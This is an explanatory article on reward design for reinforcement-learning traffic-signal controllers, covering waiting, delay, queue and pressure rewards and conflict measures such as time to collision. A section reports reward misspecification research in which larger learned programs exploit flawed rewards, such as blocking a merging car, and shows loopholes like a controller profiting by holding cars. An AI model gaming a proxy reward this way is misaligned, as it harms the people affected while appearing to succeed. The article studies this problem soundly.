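# Waiting-time rewards in learned traffic-signal control and their effect on vehicle conflicts

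## How a learned traffic signal works and how its safety is measured

A traffic signal gives some movements through an intersection a green light and others a red one. Under fixed-time control, the signal repeats a preset plan regardless of traffic. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train computer programs, called controllers, to run signals. The controller tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually chooses more often the actions that bring high rewards.

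The reward usually tracks waiting time or something close to it. It doesn't include how close two cars came to colliding, so a controller can cut the average wait and still produce more near-misses. In *SafeLight*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2023) found that a controller trained only for efficiency kept traffic moving better than a fixed-time plan but had more collisions. Karbasi, Yang and Razavi (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Traffic Signal Control and Connected and Automated Vehicles*, also trained a controller on waiting time, but counted far fewer near-misses than under a fixed-time plan. The first study counted collisions and the second counted near-misses, so it helps to look at how each measured safety before comparing their results.

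### One decision of a learned controller

Karbasi and colleagues simulate an intersection with four approaches of four lanes each in SUMO, an open-source simulator that moves every vehicle separately. The controller's input divides the approaches into 80 cells, which are short near the stop line and longer farther back. The cells hold vehicle positions but not speeds, so a car approaching at 50 km/h and a car standing in the same cell produce the same input.

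The controller uses this input to pick one of four phases, which are sets of movements that have green at the same time. The phases are north–south straight and right, north–south left, east–west straight and right, and east–west left. The left turns are protected, meaning they have their own green; a permitted left turn shares its green with oncoming traffic and must yield to it. The chosen phase runs for 10 seconds. If the controller picks the same phase again, it runs for 10 more seconds. If it picks a different phase, 4 seconds of yellow come first.

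Then comes the reward. The program adds up the waiting time of all vehicles at the intersection, where a vehicle counts as waiting while it moves slower than 0.1 m/s, and compares the total with the total at the previous decision. A fall in waiting earns a positive reward. (The printed equation has the subtraction the wrong way round, but the text makes the intention clear.)

The controller learns from that number through the Q-learning update, given here in its standard form:

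$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the traffic the controller observed, $a_t$ is the phase it picked, $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is its current estimate of all the reward that will follow from that choice, and $r_{t+1}$ is the reward it then received. The "max" term is the estimate for the best phase available in the new traffic, $s_{t+1}$. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much one experience changes the estimate, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards.

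Suppose waiting fell from 300 to 260 seconds, so the reward is 40. The old estimate was 100, and the best next estimate is 90. Karbasi and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9, so the updated target is 40 + 0.9 × 90 = 121, which is 21 above the old estimate. The update raises the estimate by 21 times $\alpha$. Their $\alpha$ is 0.0001, so a single decision raises it by only 0.0021. With their $\gamma$, a reward ten decisions away, or about two minutes, has roughly a third of the weight of an immediate one.

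A table of Q-values would be too large, because 80 cells make more than 10²⁴ patterns if each cell is either full or empty. Instead, a neural network with five hidden layers of 400 units estimates the four Q-values. It trains on random samples from a memory of past decisions. The controller usually chooses the phase with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random to keep learning about the alternatives.

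An acyclic controller can run the phases in any order, while a cyclic one keeps a fixed order and only lengthens or shortens each phase. Du and colleagues tested both. The distinction matters for any real installation because signal programs on the street forbid many phase changes that simulators allow. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) imposed American sequencing rules on controllers that had trained without them, and the middle levels of strictness ruled out roughly 43 percent of phase changes. When a controller selected a forbidden change, the signal held the current phase.

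### The reward and the outcome wanted

The Q-learning update uses only the reward $r_{t+1}$ to evaluate traffic. If $r$ measures only waiting, the Q-values predict only waiting, so a phase change that saves a few seconds but forces three drivers to brake hard will rank above a choice that does neither.

This is called reward misspecification. The designers want short waits and few near-misses, but the reward includes only the waits. A misspecified reward can still produce a good signal if whatever shortens waits also keeps cars apart. One can only find out whether it does by measuring near-misses separately from the reward.

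In their benchmark, Al Rafi and colleagues train controllers on the usual reward in one simulated environment, then test them on a different objective in a second simulation that represents the real world. The second objective is a weighted sum of costs that can include carbon dioxide and near-misses. The penalty for the mismatch is the score of a controller trained directly on the second objective minus the score of the controller under test. They found that the mismatch consistently hurt performance, though they measured this only in simulation.

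### From crashes to near-misses

Crashes are the obvious measure of safety, but a single intersection has too few of them for the count to be reliable. The Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) explains why. Yearly crash counts roughly follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, so a site with 100 expected crashes will usually have between 80 and 120. One group of 84 intersections without signals averaged 4 crashes a year each, and at that rate an intersection takes 25 years to reach 100. Over three years, with 12 crashes expected, sites with the same underlying risk would mostly have between 5 and 19.

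This also makes before-and-after comparisons unreliable. If an agency picks its worst sites from a short record, some will be on the list because of bad luck, and their crash counts will tend to drop even if nobody fixes anything. A city that first tried a learned controller at its most notorious junction would risk crediting the controller with a drop that would have happened anyway.

To measure safety, researchers count conflicts, which are encounters in which two road users come so close in time and space that they risk colliding if neither changes course or speed. Observers began recording conflicts by eye in the late 1960s, watching for hard braking and swerving. In a simulator, every vehicle's position is known, so software can count the conflicts.

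The usual yardstick is time to collision (TTC), the seconds until two vehicles would hit if both kept their present speed and path. For a vehicle following another, SUMO's *SSM Device* documentation defines it as the gap divided by the closing speed:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{v_{\text{follower}} - v_{\text{leader}}}$$

If a car at 14 m/s is 12 metres behind a car at 8 m/s, the gap closes at 6 m/s and the time to collision (TTC) is 2 seconds. There is no TTC if the follower is no faster than the leader, however small the gap, so TTC can't be used to detect tailgating at the leader's speed.

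SUMO computes TTC differently when paths cross. Suppose a left-turning car reaches the shared patch of road first, and an oncoming car is 18 metres from the patch at 12 m/s, so it will arrive in 1.5 seconds. If the turning car needs 2 seconds to clear the patch, it would still be there when the oncoming car arrived, and the TTC is 1.5 seconds. If the turning car needs only 1.2 seconds, SUMO computes no TTC, because the cars will miss each other at their current speeds.

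They would miss by 0.3 seconds, which most drivers would call a near-miss. Post-encroachment time (PET) measures this interval, from when the first vehicle leaves the shared patch to when the second enters it. Another measure is the deceleration needed to avoid a crash (DRAC). For one vehicle following another, it is the squared speed difference divided by twice the gap, so the 14 m/s car above would have to brake at 36 / 24 = 1.5 m/s², which is mild even though 2 seconds to impact sounds alarming.

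### How counting rules change the result

The same car, with its TTC of 2 seconds, counts as a conflict under SUMO's default threshold of 3 seconds but not under the 1.5 seconds that Karbasi and colleagues used for human drivers. The sample crossing encounter in SUMO's documentation has a minimum TTC of 1.48 seconds, so it would count under both thresholds, though only just under the second. There is no agreed threshold. *A systematic review of traffic conflict-based safety measures* found that thresholds vary with the traffic environment, the source of the data and the purpose of the study.

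Karbasi and colleagues also set a threshold of 0.5 seconds for automated vehicles, reasoning that these vehicles can safely drive closer together. The lower threshold may be fair, but it must account for some of the fall in conflicts that they report when automated vehicles replace human drivers.

A low TTC does not always mean danger. Suppose a driver brakes steadily at 3 m/s² to stop 2.5 metres behind a standing car. When the speed has fallen to 4 m/s, the gap is about 5.2 metres and the TTC is 1.3 seconds, so this firm, controlled stop counts as a rear-end conflict even under the stricter 1.5-second threshold. Yet the deceleration needed to avoid a crash is only about 1.5 m/s², half of SUMO's default limit for that measure. A count based on TTC alone will therefore partly depend on how often cars stop behind other cars.

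The number of conflicts also depends on what counts as one conflict. SUMO writes one record per encounter, from the standpoint of a vehicle that carries the logging device. If both vehicles carry it, one near-miss can appear twice unless the analyst filters the file. A car that closes too fast on three different vehicles ahead of it produces three events, but a count of vehicles with at least one conflict would include it once. Any of these choices is defensible as long as it is applied to both signals, but they make totals from different papers nearly impossible to compare.

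The total number of conflicts can rise while the conflict rate, conflicts divided by vehicles served, falls. Suppose that in one hour a fixed-time signal serves 1,000 vehicles with 200 conflicts, and a learned controller serves 1,500 with 240. The learned controller's total is 20 percent higher, but its rate is 20 percent lower, at 0.16 instead of 0.20. If the other 500 vehicles are still queuing at the fixed-time signal when the simulation stops, many of their conflicts have not happened yet, so the rate is the fairer measure. If the faster signal has drawn 500 extra vehicles to the intersection, the neighbourhood has more conflicts than before, and the total matters more.

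### What SUMO leaves out

SUMO's default drivers do not crash into the car ahead, by design. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO’s Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, explain the rule behind this. At every step the follower's speed $v$ has to satisfy

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + v\tau \le \frac{V^2}{2B} + g$$

The left side is the follower's braking distance at deceleration $b$, plus the distance it covers during a minimum time headway $\tau$. The right side is the leader's braking distance from speed $V$ at deceleration $B$, plus the gap $g$ between the two vehicles. A driver who obeys this condition can always stop in time. Erdmann and Wagner, who work on SUMO, call this absence of crashes a "show-stopper" for modelling traffic safety. Modellers can add perception errors or slower reactions to bring crashes back, but turning these into a proper safety model takes considerable work.

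In signal studies, a badly timed phase change therefore shows up mostly as hard braking. According to SUMO's *Safety* documentation, a yellow too short for the speed of traffic causes emergency braking by default, which can lead to a rear-end collision. Real drivers looking at their phones would have this collision more often.

Collision counts from SUMO also need care for other reasons. By default, the program registers a collision between vehicles on the same stretch of road whenever the gap drops below a set minimum, normally 2.5 metres, so some "collisions" involve no contact. It doesn't record overlaps between vehicles inside the intersection unless the user turns that check on. Du and colleagues produced collisions by raising the probability that simulated drivers ignore vehicles already in the intersection. Their figures are therefore stress-test results, which can be used to compare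 how signals perform with reckless drivers but not to forecast crashes per year.

The conflict records also have limitations. SUMO treats crossing lanes as if they met at right angles and ignores sideways conflicts between neighbouring lanes. The logging device covers only vehicles, so it does not record conflicts with pedestrians.

### How well simulated conflicts predict crashes

The best-documented test of whether simulated conflicts correspond to real crashes used VISSIM, a commercial simulator, rather than SUMO. The Federal Highway Administration's 2009 brief, *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, describes how researchers simulated 83 urban intersections with signals and compared the conflicts with crash histories from insurance claims. Conflicts explained about 41 percent of the variation in crashes between sites (an R-squared of 0.41). The rank correlation was 0.463, so ranking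 intersections by conflicts would put many of them in the wrong order. Models that used only daily traffic volume did better, with an R-squared of 0.68, although the comparison slightly favours them because they drew on whole days of traffic and the simulations covered only the morning peak.

Simulated crossing conflicts did not correlate significantly with crashes, and the simulation produced too few of them. In the Federal Highway Administration's tally for the 83 sites, 94.2 percent of simulated conflicts were of one type, almost certainly rear-end, and 0.2 percent were of the smallest type, almost certainly crossing. This matters a good deal for signals with permitted left turns, where a turning car can meet oncoming traffic. Total conflicts can fall solely because there are fewer rear-end conflicts in queues, which does not show whether turning is any safer.

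The study found about 20,000 conflicts for each real crash, but the ratio differed by type of conflict, so a fall in conflicts can't be reliably converted into a number of crashes prevented.

The evidence linking conflicts to crashes is somewhat stronger for conflicts observed on real roads. *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety* reports a significant relation between crash counts and PET counts taken manually from video, frame by frame. In *Calibrating Driver Aggression Parameters in Microscopic Simulation Using Safety-Surrogate Measures*, Hong and Abbas try to make simulation more realistic by tuning VISSIM's driver parameters until it reproduces conflicts observed on real roads. The *systematic review* nonetheless lists the scarcity of validation studies among the critical gaps in the field.

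Another problem with applying the 83-site result to learned signals is that it compared different intersections, and busy intersections tend to have more conflicts and more crashes whatever the signal does. A study of a learned controller changes the signal at the same intersection. Federal Highway Administration researchers came closer to this when they simulated 11 pairs of alternative designs, but they checked the results against crash-prediction formulas rather than actual crashes. Often one design in a pair had more conflicts while the other had more severe ones, and the brief leaves open how to weigh number against severity.

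## What waiting-time, queue and pressure rewards leave out

Most learned signal controllers are trained on rewards that include no measure of vehicle conflicts. *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 recent studies of controllers that coordinate several intersections. Nearly all the rewards used queue length, waiting time, delay, speed or throughput (the number of vehicles that get through), alone or in combination. A dozen studies used queue length alone, and one included an index of collision risk.

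### The common formulas

Karbasi and colleagues reward the change in accumulated waiting time. If $W_t$ is the total waiting time of the vehicles at the intersection at decision $t$, the reward is

$$r_t = W_{t-1} - W_t$$

A delay reward also counts the time that vehicles lose by moving slowly. Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, calculate it from speeds. In a simulation step of $\delta$ seconds, a standing car loses the whole step and a car at half the speed limit loses half of it. The reward is minus the total over all approaching vehicles and all steps since the last decision:

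$$r_t = -\sum_{v}\sum_{\text{steps}} \delta\left(1 - \frac{s_v}{s_{\max}}\right)$$

where $s_v$ is the vehicle's speed and $s_{\max}$ the highest speed allowed. Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, instead take each vehicle's delay from SUMO, which calls it "time loss", and divide it by 300 seconds, the longest delay they expect.

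The queue reward is simpler. With $q_{t,j}$ vehicles queuing on lane $j$, it is

$$r_t = -\sum_j q_{t,j}$$

Wire loops under the road surface can supply these counts, whereas a waiting-time reward needs equipment that can recognise individual vehicles.

Pressure is the number of vehicles on the lanes entering the intersection minus the number on the lanes leaving it:

$$r_t = -\left(N_{\text{in}} - N_{\text{out}}\right)$$

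Some versions use traffic density instead of counts. Pressure comes from max-pressure control, a hand-written rule that gives green to the phase with the highest pressure. If 20 cars are waiting to enter a road that already holds 18, the pressure is only 2, and the rule gives green to a phase with 12 cars waiting for an empty road instead. This keeps the signal from sending cars into a road that has no room for them, but it requires detectors on the far side of the intersection, which is why Cabrejas Egea and colleagues left pressure out of their comparison.

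### Why designers don't reward travel time directly

Drivers care about travel time, but it is hard to use as a reward. A trip's duration is known only when the trip ends, many decisions after the phase change that lengthened it. Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* that it also depends on things the signal can't change, such as how fast cars drive on an open road. Many designers therefore combined several substitutes for travel time using hand-picked weights, and Zheng and colleagues found that small changes in the weights could change the results dramatically.

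They propose queue length alone and prove that, in a simplified intersection, it leads to the same goal as travel time. A queue of 12 cars produces 12 vehicle-seconds of waiting every second. Over $\tau$ seconds with an average queue of $\bar q$, the total is $\tau \bar q$, which $N$ vehicles share. Adding the time needed to drive a road of length $l$ at free speed $\mu$ gives the average travel time:

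$$\bar T = \frac{\tau \bar q}{N} + \frac{l}{\mu}$$

Suppose 300 vehicles pass in 600 seconds and the average queue is 12 vehicles. Together they wait 7,200 vehicle-seconds, or 24 seconds each. If the approach takes 20 seconds at full speed, the average travel time is 44 seconds. The signal can't change the 20 seconds, so it can shorten the trip only by shortening the queue.

The proof assumes no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and treats every car as either driving freely or standing still, so braking and pulling away take no time. This simplification is reasonable for estimating travel time, but it removes the moments in which rear-end conflicts happen.

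### What comparisons of rewards found

Zheng and colleagues tested several rewards in SUMO with steady artificial traffic. The average travel time was 31.66 seconds with the queue reward, 33.21 seconds with a reward that counted all vehicles on the approaches, and 105.57 seconds with a reward based on delay alone.

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues got a different result for delay. They modelled a real four-way junction in Greater Manchester, calibrated the model with three and a half months of sensor data, and trained ten controllers for each reward. They then ran the best controller for each reward through 100 simulations at each of three traffic levels. The table gives the average waiting time per vehicle in seconds.

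| Reward or controller | 1,714 vehicles/h | 2,117 vehicles/h | 2,400 vehicles/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed, scaled by demand | 6.13 | 8.22 | 14.33 |
| Queue length | 6.59 | 8.97 | 16.21 |
| Delay | 6.79 | 9.23 | 15.84 |
| Waiting time since last decision | 6.64 | 11.88 | 26.27 |
| Change in waiting time | 7.15 | 16.59 | 29.21 |
| Throughput | 28.02 | 51.16 | 55.72 |
| Conventional vehicle-actuated signal | 8.70 | 14.76 | 27.90 |

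Rewarding higher speeds gave the shortest waits at every traffic level. At the two higher levels, rewarding shorter waiting times gave longer waits than a conventional signal that extends its green while cars keep coming. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest that speeds and queues work better because they describe a single moment, whereas waiting times also depend on earlier ones. A speed reward also penalises slow movement in congestion, which queue and waiting-time rewards don't count.

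The large gaps in this table are more reliable than the small ones. The table uses only the best of ten training runs, so the order of the speed, queue and delay rewards might change with a typical run. The original table also lists a delay reward scaled by demand, but its figures are identical to those in the queue-length row, probably because of a copying error.

In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, Alsaqabi (2026) trained a cyclic controller on traffic counts from an intersection in Kuwait and tested the effect of removing parts of its reward. The full reward added points for vehicles served and subtracted points for queues and waiting time. It gave an average delay of 27.81 seconds, against 49.11 for a fixed-time plan. Alsaqabi's "delay" counts only time spent below 0.1 m/s, so it is waiting time in the usual sense. It rose to 30.67 seconds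 without the waiting term, 32.67 without the queue term, and 76.61 without either, which is much worse than the fixed-time plan.

The small losses make sense because queue length is the rate at which waiting time builds up, so the two largely measure the same thing. Throughput measures something else. In Alsaqabi's main test, the learned, actuated and fixed-time signals each served about 36,225 vehicles in a day, differing by fewer than five. Nearly every car that arrives gets through eventually, so throughput is a poor measure of how well the signal is working.

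Throughput can still work as a reward if the program accounts for how long each decision lasts. In *Efficiency and Equity are Both Essential*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used one-second decisions, but a phase change added five seconds of yellow and red, making that decision six seconds long. If the program discounts once per decision, the controller gets a bonus for changing the phase whenever cars pass during the extra seconds. Yan and colleagues discounted by the second instead. Controllers trained without this correction learned poorly in both light and heavy traffic.

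None of these comparisons measured conflicts. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues considered rewarding accident avoidance but left it out because, they argued, signal hardware already handles it. Their simulated hardware enforced minimum green times and a safe interval between conflicting greens. These rules stop two crossing streams from getting green together but don't measure how hard drivers have to brake.

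### What rewarding a fall in waiting optimises

The change-in-waiting reward looks as if it encourages the controller to make waiting fall, even if it has to let waiting build up first. Adding up the rewards shows that this isn't so. Let $W_0$ be the total waiting time at the start. The return, which is the discounted sum of all later rewards, is

$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}\left(W_{k-1} - W_k\right) = W_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}W_k$$

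Each later total $W_k$ appears twice, first with a minus sign and weight $\gamma^{k-1}$, then with a plus sign and weight $\gamma^k$. The difference between the two weights is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$. (The sum assumes that waiting doesn't grow so fast that discounting fails to shrink it.)

As a check, suppose waiting falls from 300 seconds to 200 and stays there, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The controller receives one reward of 100 and then rewards of zero. The formula gives 300 − 0.1 × (200 / 0.1), which is also 100.

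The controller can't change $W_0$, so it maximises its return by keeping the later totals low. In theory, a reward of $-W_t$ at every decision would lead to the same behaviour. A controller gains nothing overall by letting a queue build up just to clear it, because the penalty for the rise comes before the reward for the fall.

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 1$, everything cancels except the first and last totals, so the total reward is zero for a day that starts and ends with an empty intersection, however long people waited in between. This reward therefore needs a discount factor below 1, while the proof for the queue reward assumes exactly 1. With the 0.9 that Karbasi and colleagues use, waiting thirty decisions ahead, or five to seven minutes, has about 5 percent of the weight of waiting at the next decision, so congestion that builds slowly hardly affects the choice of phase.

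The derivation also shows that copying their printed equation, which reverses the subtraction to $W_t - W_{t-1}$, would train a controller to make waiting as long as possible, for instance by giving green to empty lanes.

### Aggregation: whose waiting counts

Even a correct total can hide long waits for some drivers. If 90 vehicles wait 10 seconds each and 10 vehicles wait 110 seconds each, the mean wait is 20 seconds, the same as if all 100 had waited 20 seconds. Both cases add 2,000 vehicle-seconds of queuing, so an undiscounted queue reward is the same for both.

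Yan and colleagues describe how maximising throughput can go wrong. If the north–south road is saturated and the east–west road has only a few cars, keeping north–south green permanently maximises throughput. The cars on the side road then wait intolerably long, because each counts the same as a car that has just arrived.

A reward based on accumulated waiting is less vulnerable. If each vehicle's waiting time stays in the total until the vehicle leaves, a car in its 110th second of waiting adds 110 to $W$, while one in its first second adds 1. Summed over every second without discounting, a wait of $w$ seconds adds $w(w+1)/2$ to the penalty. The total penalty is then 66,000 in the unequal case above and 21,000 in the equal one, so the reward strongly favours releasing the cars that have waited longest.

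Yan and colleagues build a similar preference into a throughput reward. A car that passes the light earns $T^{\eta}$ instead of 1, where $T$ is its travel time so far and $\eta$ is an "equity factor". Setting $\eta$ to 0 gives plain throughput. At 0.25, a car that has been travelling for 120 seconds earns about 1.6 times as much as one that has been travelling for 20.

Setting $\eta$ too high creates a new problem. Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99 per second. Releasing a lone car after 20 seconds earns 20, but waiting one more second earns 0.99 × 21 = 20.79, so the controller profits by holding the car at an empty intersection. Yan and colleagues derive an upper limit on $\eta$ to prevent this:

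$$\eta < \frac{\ln \gamma}{\ln\left(\tau/(\tau+1)\right)}$$

where $\tau$ is the car's travel time in seconds at the moment of the decision. In their tests, 0.25 worked best across light and heavy traffic. At 4,500 to 5,500 vehicles an hour, their controller served 86.27 percent of the traffic, compared with 81.75 percent for max-pressure control, even though they had tuned the max-pressure rule separately for every test.

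Rewards that count vehicles also give a full bus the same weight as a car with one person in it. Zhang and colleagues instead use a reward equal to minus the number of delayed people, including everyone in vehicles moving below 5 km/h and every pedestrian waiting to cross. In a VISSIM simulation of a three-intersection corridor in Melbourne, their controller reduced average off-peak vehicle delay from 166 seconds under a fixed-time plan to 98 seconds, and the pedestrian wait from 317 seconds to 77. Another learned controller cut the pedestrian wait to 46 seconds, but its vehicle delay was 156 seconds.

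Counting people changes whose time matters, and the equity factor gives more weight to long waits. Neither measures how close vehicles come to each other.

### Omission: what never enters the sum

Two hypothetical drivers approach the back of a queue at 14 m/s. One brakes gently at 2 m/s² and takes 7 seconds to cover the last 49 metres. The other stays at 14 m/s for 2.3 seconds, then brakes at 6 m/s² and stops at the same place after about 4.7 seconds in all. Both set off again when the queue moves.

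The delay reward is exactly the same for both. Over a trip of $T$ seconds and $L$ metres, the formula adds up to

$$\sum \delta\left(1-\frac{s}{s_{\max}}\right) = T - \frac{L}{s_{\max}}$$

because speed multiplied by time adds up to distance. Only the length of the trip and the time it took remain, and both drivers have the same values for each. A waiting-time reward does distinguish them slightly, because the second driver stops 2.3 seconds earlier and so waits 2.3 seconds longer. But a car that had simply arrived 2.3 seconds earlier and braked gently would add the same amount.

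These rewards also leave out the gaps between vehicles. If a car at 14 m/s follows another at 10 m/s, the time to collision (TTC) is 3 seconds at a gap of 12 metres and 15 seconds at a gap of 60 metres. Delay and speed rewards use each car's speed separately, so they give the same value in both cases. Queue and waiting-time rewards count neither car, since both are moving, and pressure only counts how many cars are on each side of the intersection. A reward would need to compare vehicles with each other, or use another estimate of risk, to include a conflict.

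A reward that makes waiting times more equal also leaves out vehicle conflicts. Every driver could wait exactly 20 seconds even if half of them had to brake hard to avoid the car in front. Changing the weights on waiting times can't fix this, because waiting times contain no information about braking.

### Misspecified rewards in more capable systems

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) examines flawed rewards outside signal control. The researchers trained programs of different sizes on such rewards in four settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, blood glucose monitoring and an Atari game. They then scored the results on the outcome they actually wanted.

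In one traffic example, cars merge onto a highway, and both the flawed reward and the true one seem to encourage fast traffic. Smaller programs let a merging car join, but larger ones stop it, probably because a car that doesn't merge can't slow the traffic already on the highway. This is the aggregation fault again, because the overall figure is good but a few drivers are worse off, as on the side road in Yan and colleagues' example.

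In several cases, the program abruptly switched to a different strategy beyond a certain size, and the true outcome became sharply worse. Pan and colleagues warn that such changes happen with little warning, so testing a small version may not reveal what a larger one will do. They proposed a task for detecting these anomalies and released data and baseline detectors for it.

The benchmark by Al Rafi and colleagues shows that mismatched rewards worsen the performance of signal controllers too, but it doesn't show whether larger networks make the problem worse. The reward comparisons by Zheng, Cabrejas Egea and Alsaqabi don't show this either, because they varied the reward but not the network size.

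## How a signal change that shortens waits can cause or prevent conflicts

A learned controller affects safety only through which phases it picks and when it changes them. Some choices that shorten waits force drivers to brake hard or turn through small gaps, while others clear queues that drivers would otherwise stop behind.

### One phase change, counted two ways

In an invented example, six vehicles wait on a side street while the main road has green and two cars approach on it. Holding the main green for 10 more seconds would let both cars through but add 6 × 10 = 60 vehicle-seconds of waiting on the side street. Switching now would stop the two cars for 12 seconds each, adding 24 vehicle-seconds. Switching saves 36 vehicle-seconds, so a controller trained to reduce waiting time learns to switch.

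The two main-road drivers then have to brake. At one moment the follower is still travelling at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h), the leader has slowed to 5 m/s, and the gap is 12 metres. The TTC is 12 / 8.9 = 1.35 seconds, which is a conflict under the common threshold of 1.5 seconds. Both cars are moving faster than 0.1 m/s, so the waiting counter adds no time for either.

The follower has to brake hard in this case, although a gentle stop can also produce a low TTC. If the leader keeps braking at 3 m/s², it stops after another 4.2 metres. The follower then has 16.2 metres to stop from 13.9 m/s, so it needs to brake at about 6 m/s², twice the leader's rate.

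Holding the green also makes drivers brake on the side street. If a car joins the queue there every five seconds, ten more seconds of red make two more drivers stop behind standing cars. The phase change partly moves the braking from one road to the other, and the total amount of braking depends on how fast the cars are going and how much warning the drivers get.

### Drivers caught by the yellow

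Warning is the problem when a light turns yellow. Suppose a car approaches at speed $v$, its driver takes $t_r$ seconds to react, and a comfortable deceleration is $b$. The driver needs a distance $x_{\text{stop}}$ to stop. If $T$ seconds of yellow and all-red pass before the cross traffic gets green, and the car has to travel $w$ metres beyond the stop line to get clear, it can clear from no farther away than $x_{\text{clear}}$:

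$$x_{\text{stop}} = v t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad x_{\text{clear}} = vT - w$$

If $x_{\text{stop}}$ is larger than $x_{\text{clear}}$, a car between the two distances is too close to stop comfortably and too far away to clear the intersection. This stretch of road is called the dilemma zone. A driver who brakes hard there creates a rear-end conflict with anyone following closely, and a driver who keeps going may meet cross traffic.

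A driver travelling at 13.9 m/s who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 3 m/s² needs 46.1 metres to stop. Suppose the car must travel 20 metres past the stop line to clear the intersection. With the 4-second yellow that Karbasi and colleagues used, and no all-red time, it can clear from up to 35.6 metres away, so the dilemma zone is 10.5 metres long. With a 2-second yellow, the zone would be 38 metres long.

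Each change from green to yellow can catch a driver in the zone. In a lane carrying 600 vehicles an hour at this speed, cars are 83 metres apart on average, so there is a car in the 10.5-metre zone at about one change in eight. If the signal ends this green 45 times an hour, it catches about six drivers per lane in that hour. If it ends the green 90 times, it catches about eleven.

A waiting-time reward may make a signal change more often. Short cycles tend to minimise delay (Federal Highway Administration, *Balancing Safety and Capacity in an Adaptive Signal Control System*, 2010), so a signal that adapts to reduce delay may move towards them. Poudel, Wang and colleagues trained a controller for eight signals on a university campus road, with a reward that penalised queues and long waits (*Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*,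 2025). At twice the normal demand, it cut the average vehicle wait from 42.6 seconds under a fixed-time plan to 20.5 seconds, and it changed phases more often.

Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, warn that rewards based on delay or queues can make a signal switch rapidly between phases. They argue that this breaks up platoons (groups of cars travelling together) and raises the risk of collisions. They rely on earlier work for the collision risk, because their own experiments did not count conflicts.

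### What the federal timing studies found

The Federal Highway Administration measured the effect of cycle length more directly. Its researchers simulated an intersection in VISSIM with a 45 mph main street, a 30 mph side street and protected left turns from the main street. They changed one timing setting at a time, ran six one-hour simulations for each case, and counted an encounter as a conflict if its TTC was at most 1.5 seconds and its post-encroachment time was at most 5 seconds. The standard case, with a 65-second cycle and traffic at 85 percent of capacity, produced 132 conflicts an hour, of which 111 were rear-end, 14 crossing and 7 lane-change.

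They then lengthened and shortened all the greens while keeping the traffic the same.

| Cycle length (s) | Cycles per hour | Conflicts per hour | Conflicts per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.0 | 78 | 175 | 2.2 |
| 52.5 | 69 | 161 | 2.3 |
| 59.0 | 61 | 133 | 2.2 |
| 65.0 | 55 | 132 | 2.4 |
| 72.0 | 50 | 119 | 2.4 |
| 78.0 | 46 | 117 | 2.5 |
| 84.5 | 43 | 98 | 2.3 |

The number of conflicts per cycle stays nearly constant, which suggests that most conflicts come from the signal changes themselves. Some of the fall in conflicts may instead come from greater spare capacity, because a longer cycle spends less of each hour on yellow and red.

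In a simulation of a road with three intersections, conflicts were fewer when delays were longer. With a 50-second cycle and traffic at 85 percent of capacity, the average delay was 25 seconds per vehicle and there were 430 conflicts an hour. With a 105-second cycle and traffic at full capacity, the average delay was 50 seconds and there were 340 conflicts an hour. The heavier traffic must account for part of the longer delay, but it makes the fall in conflicts more surprising.

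The difference was largest in light traffic. At 30 percent of capacity, the single intersection had 31 conflicts an hour with a 65-second cycle. In another series, where optimisation software set the cycle for each level of traffic, the cycle at this level was 38 seconds and the count was 185. The shorter cycle repeats only 1.7 times as often, so something besides the number of signal changes must have raised the count. I would trust the direction of this result more than its size.

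The length of the yellow affected conflicts less than the dilemma zone would suggest. The standard 5.5 seconds of yellow and all-red produced 132 conflicts. Adding 2 seconds reduced them to 123, and removing 2 seconds raised them to 138. With the reaction time, deceleration and clearing distance assumed above, 5.5 seconds leaves no dilemma zone at 45 mph, but 3.5 seconds leaves one of 37 metres. The effect may be small because simulated drivers are designed not to crash, so it may not hold for real drivers.

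Field experience suggests that the dilemma zone matters on fast roads. The Texas Transportation Institute developed a system that detects approaching trucks and adjusts the clearance time so that fewer of them are caught in the zone. According to the Federal Highway Administration, the system reduced red-light running by heavy trucks by 80 percent on rural high-speed roads, with little loss of efficiency and sometimes less delay. A learned controller could time its changes similarly only if it received the speeds of approaching cars, which Karbasi and colleagues' controller doesn't.

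### Left turns through oncoming traffic

Permitted left turns shorten waits because the signal spends less time on yellow and on phases that serve only a few cars. Du and colleagues note that permitted turns, alone or combined with a protected phase, reduce delay but make intersections less safe. They use federal guidelines that classify a permitted turn as unsafe if the 85th-percentile speed of oncoming traffic (the speed 15 percent of drivers exceed) is above 45 mph.

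The Federal Highway Administration compared three arrangements while varying the number of left-turning and oncoming vehicles. The table gives conflicts per hour, with crossing conflicts in brackets.

| Traffic as a share of capacity | Protected only | Protected, then permitted | Permitted only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 116 (18) | 112 (17) | 134 (23) |
| 50% | 134 (19) | 145 (18) | 192 (35) |
| 70% | 145 (18) | 166 (25) | 270 (48) |
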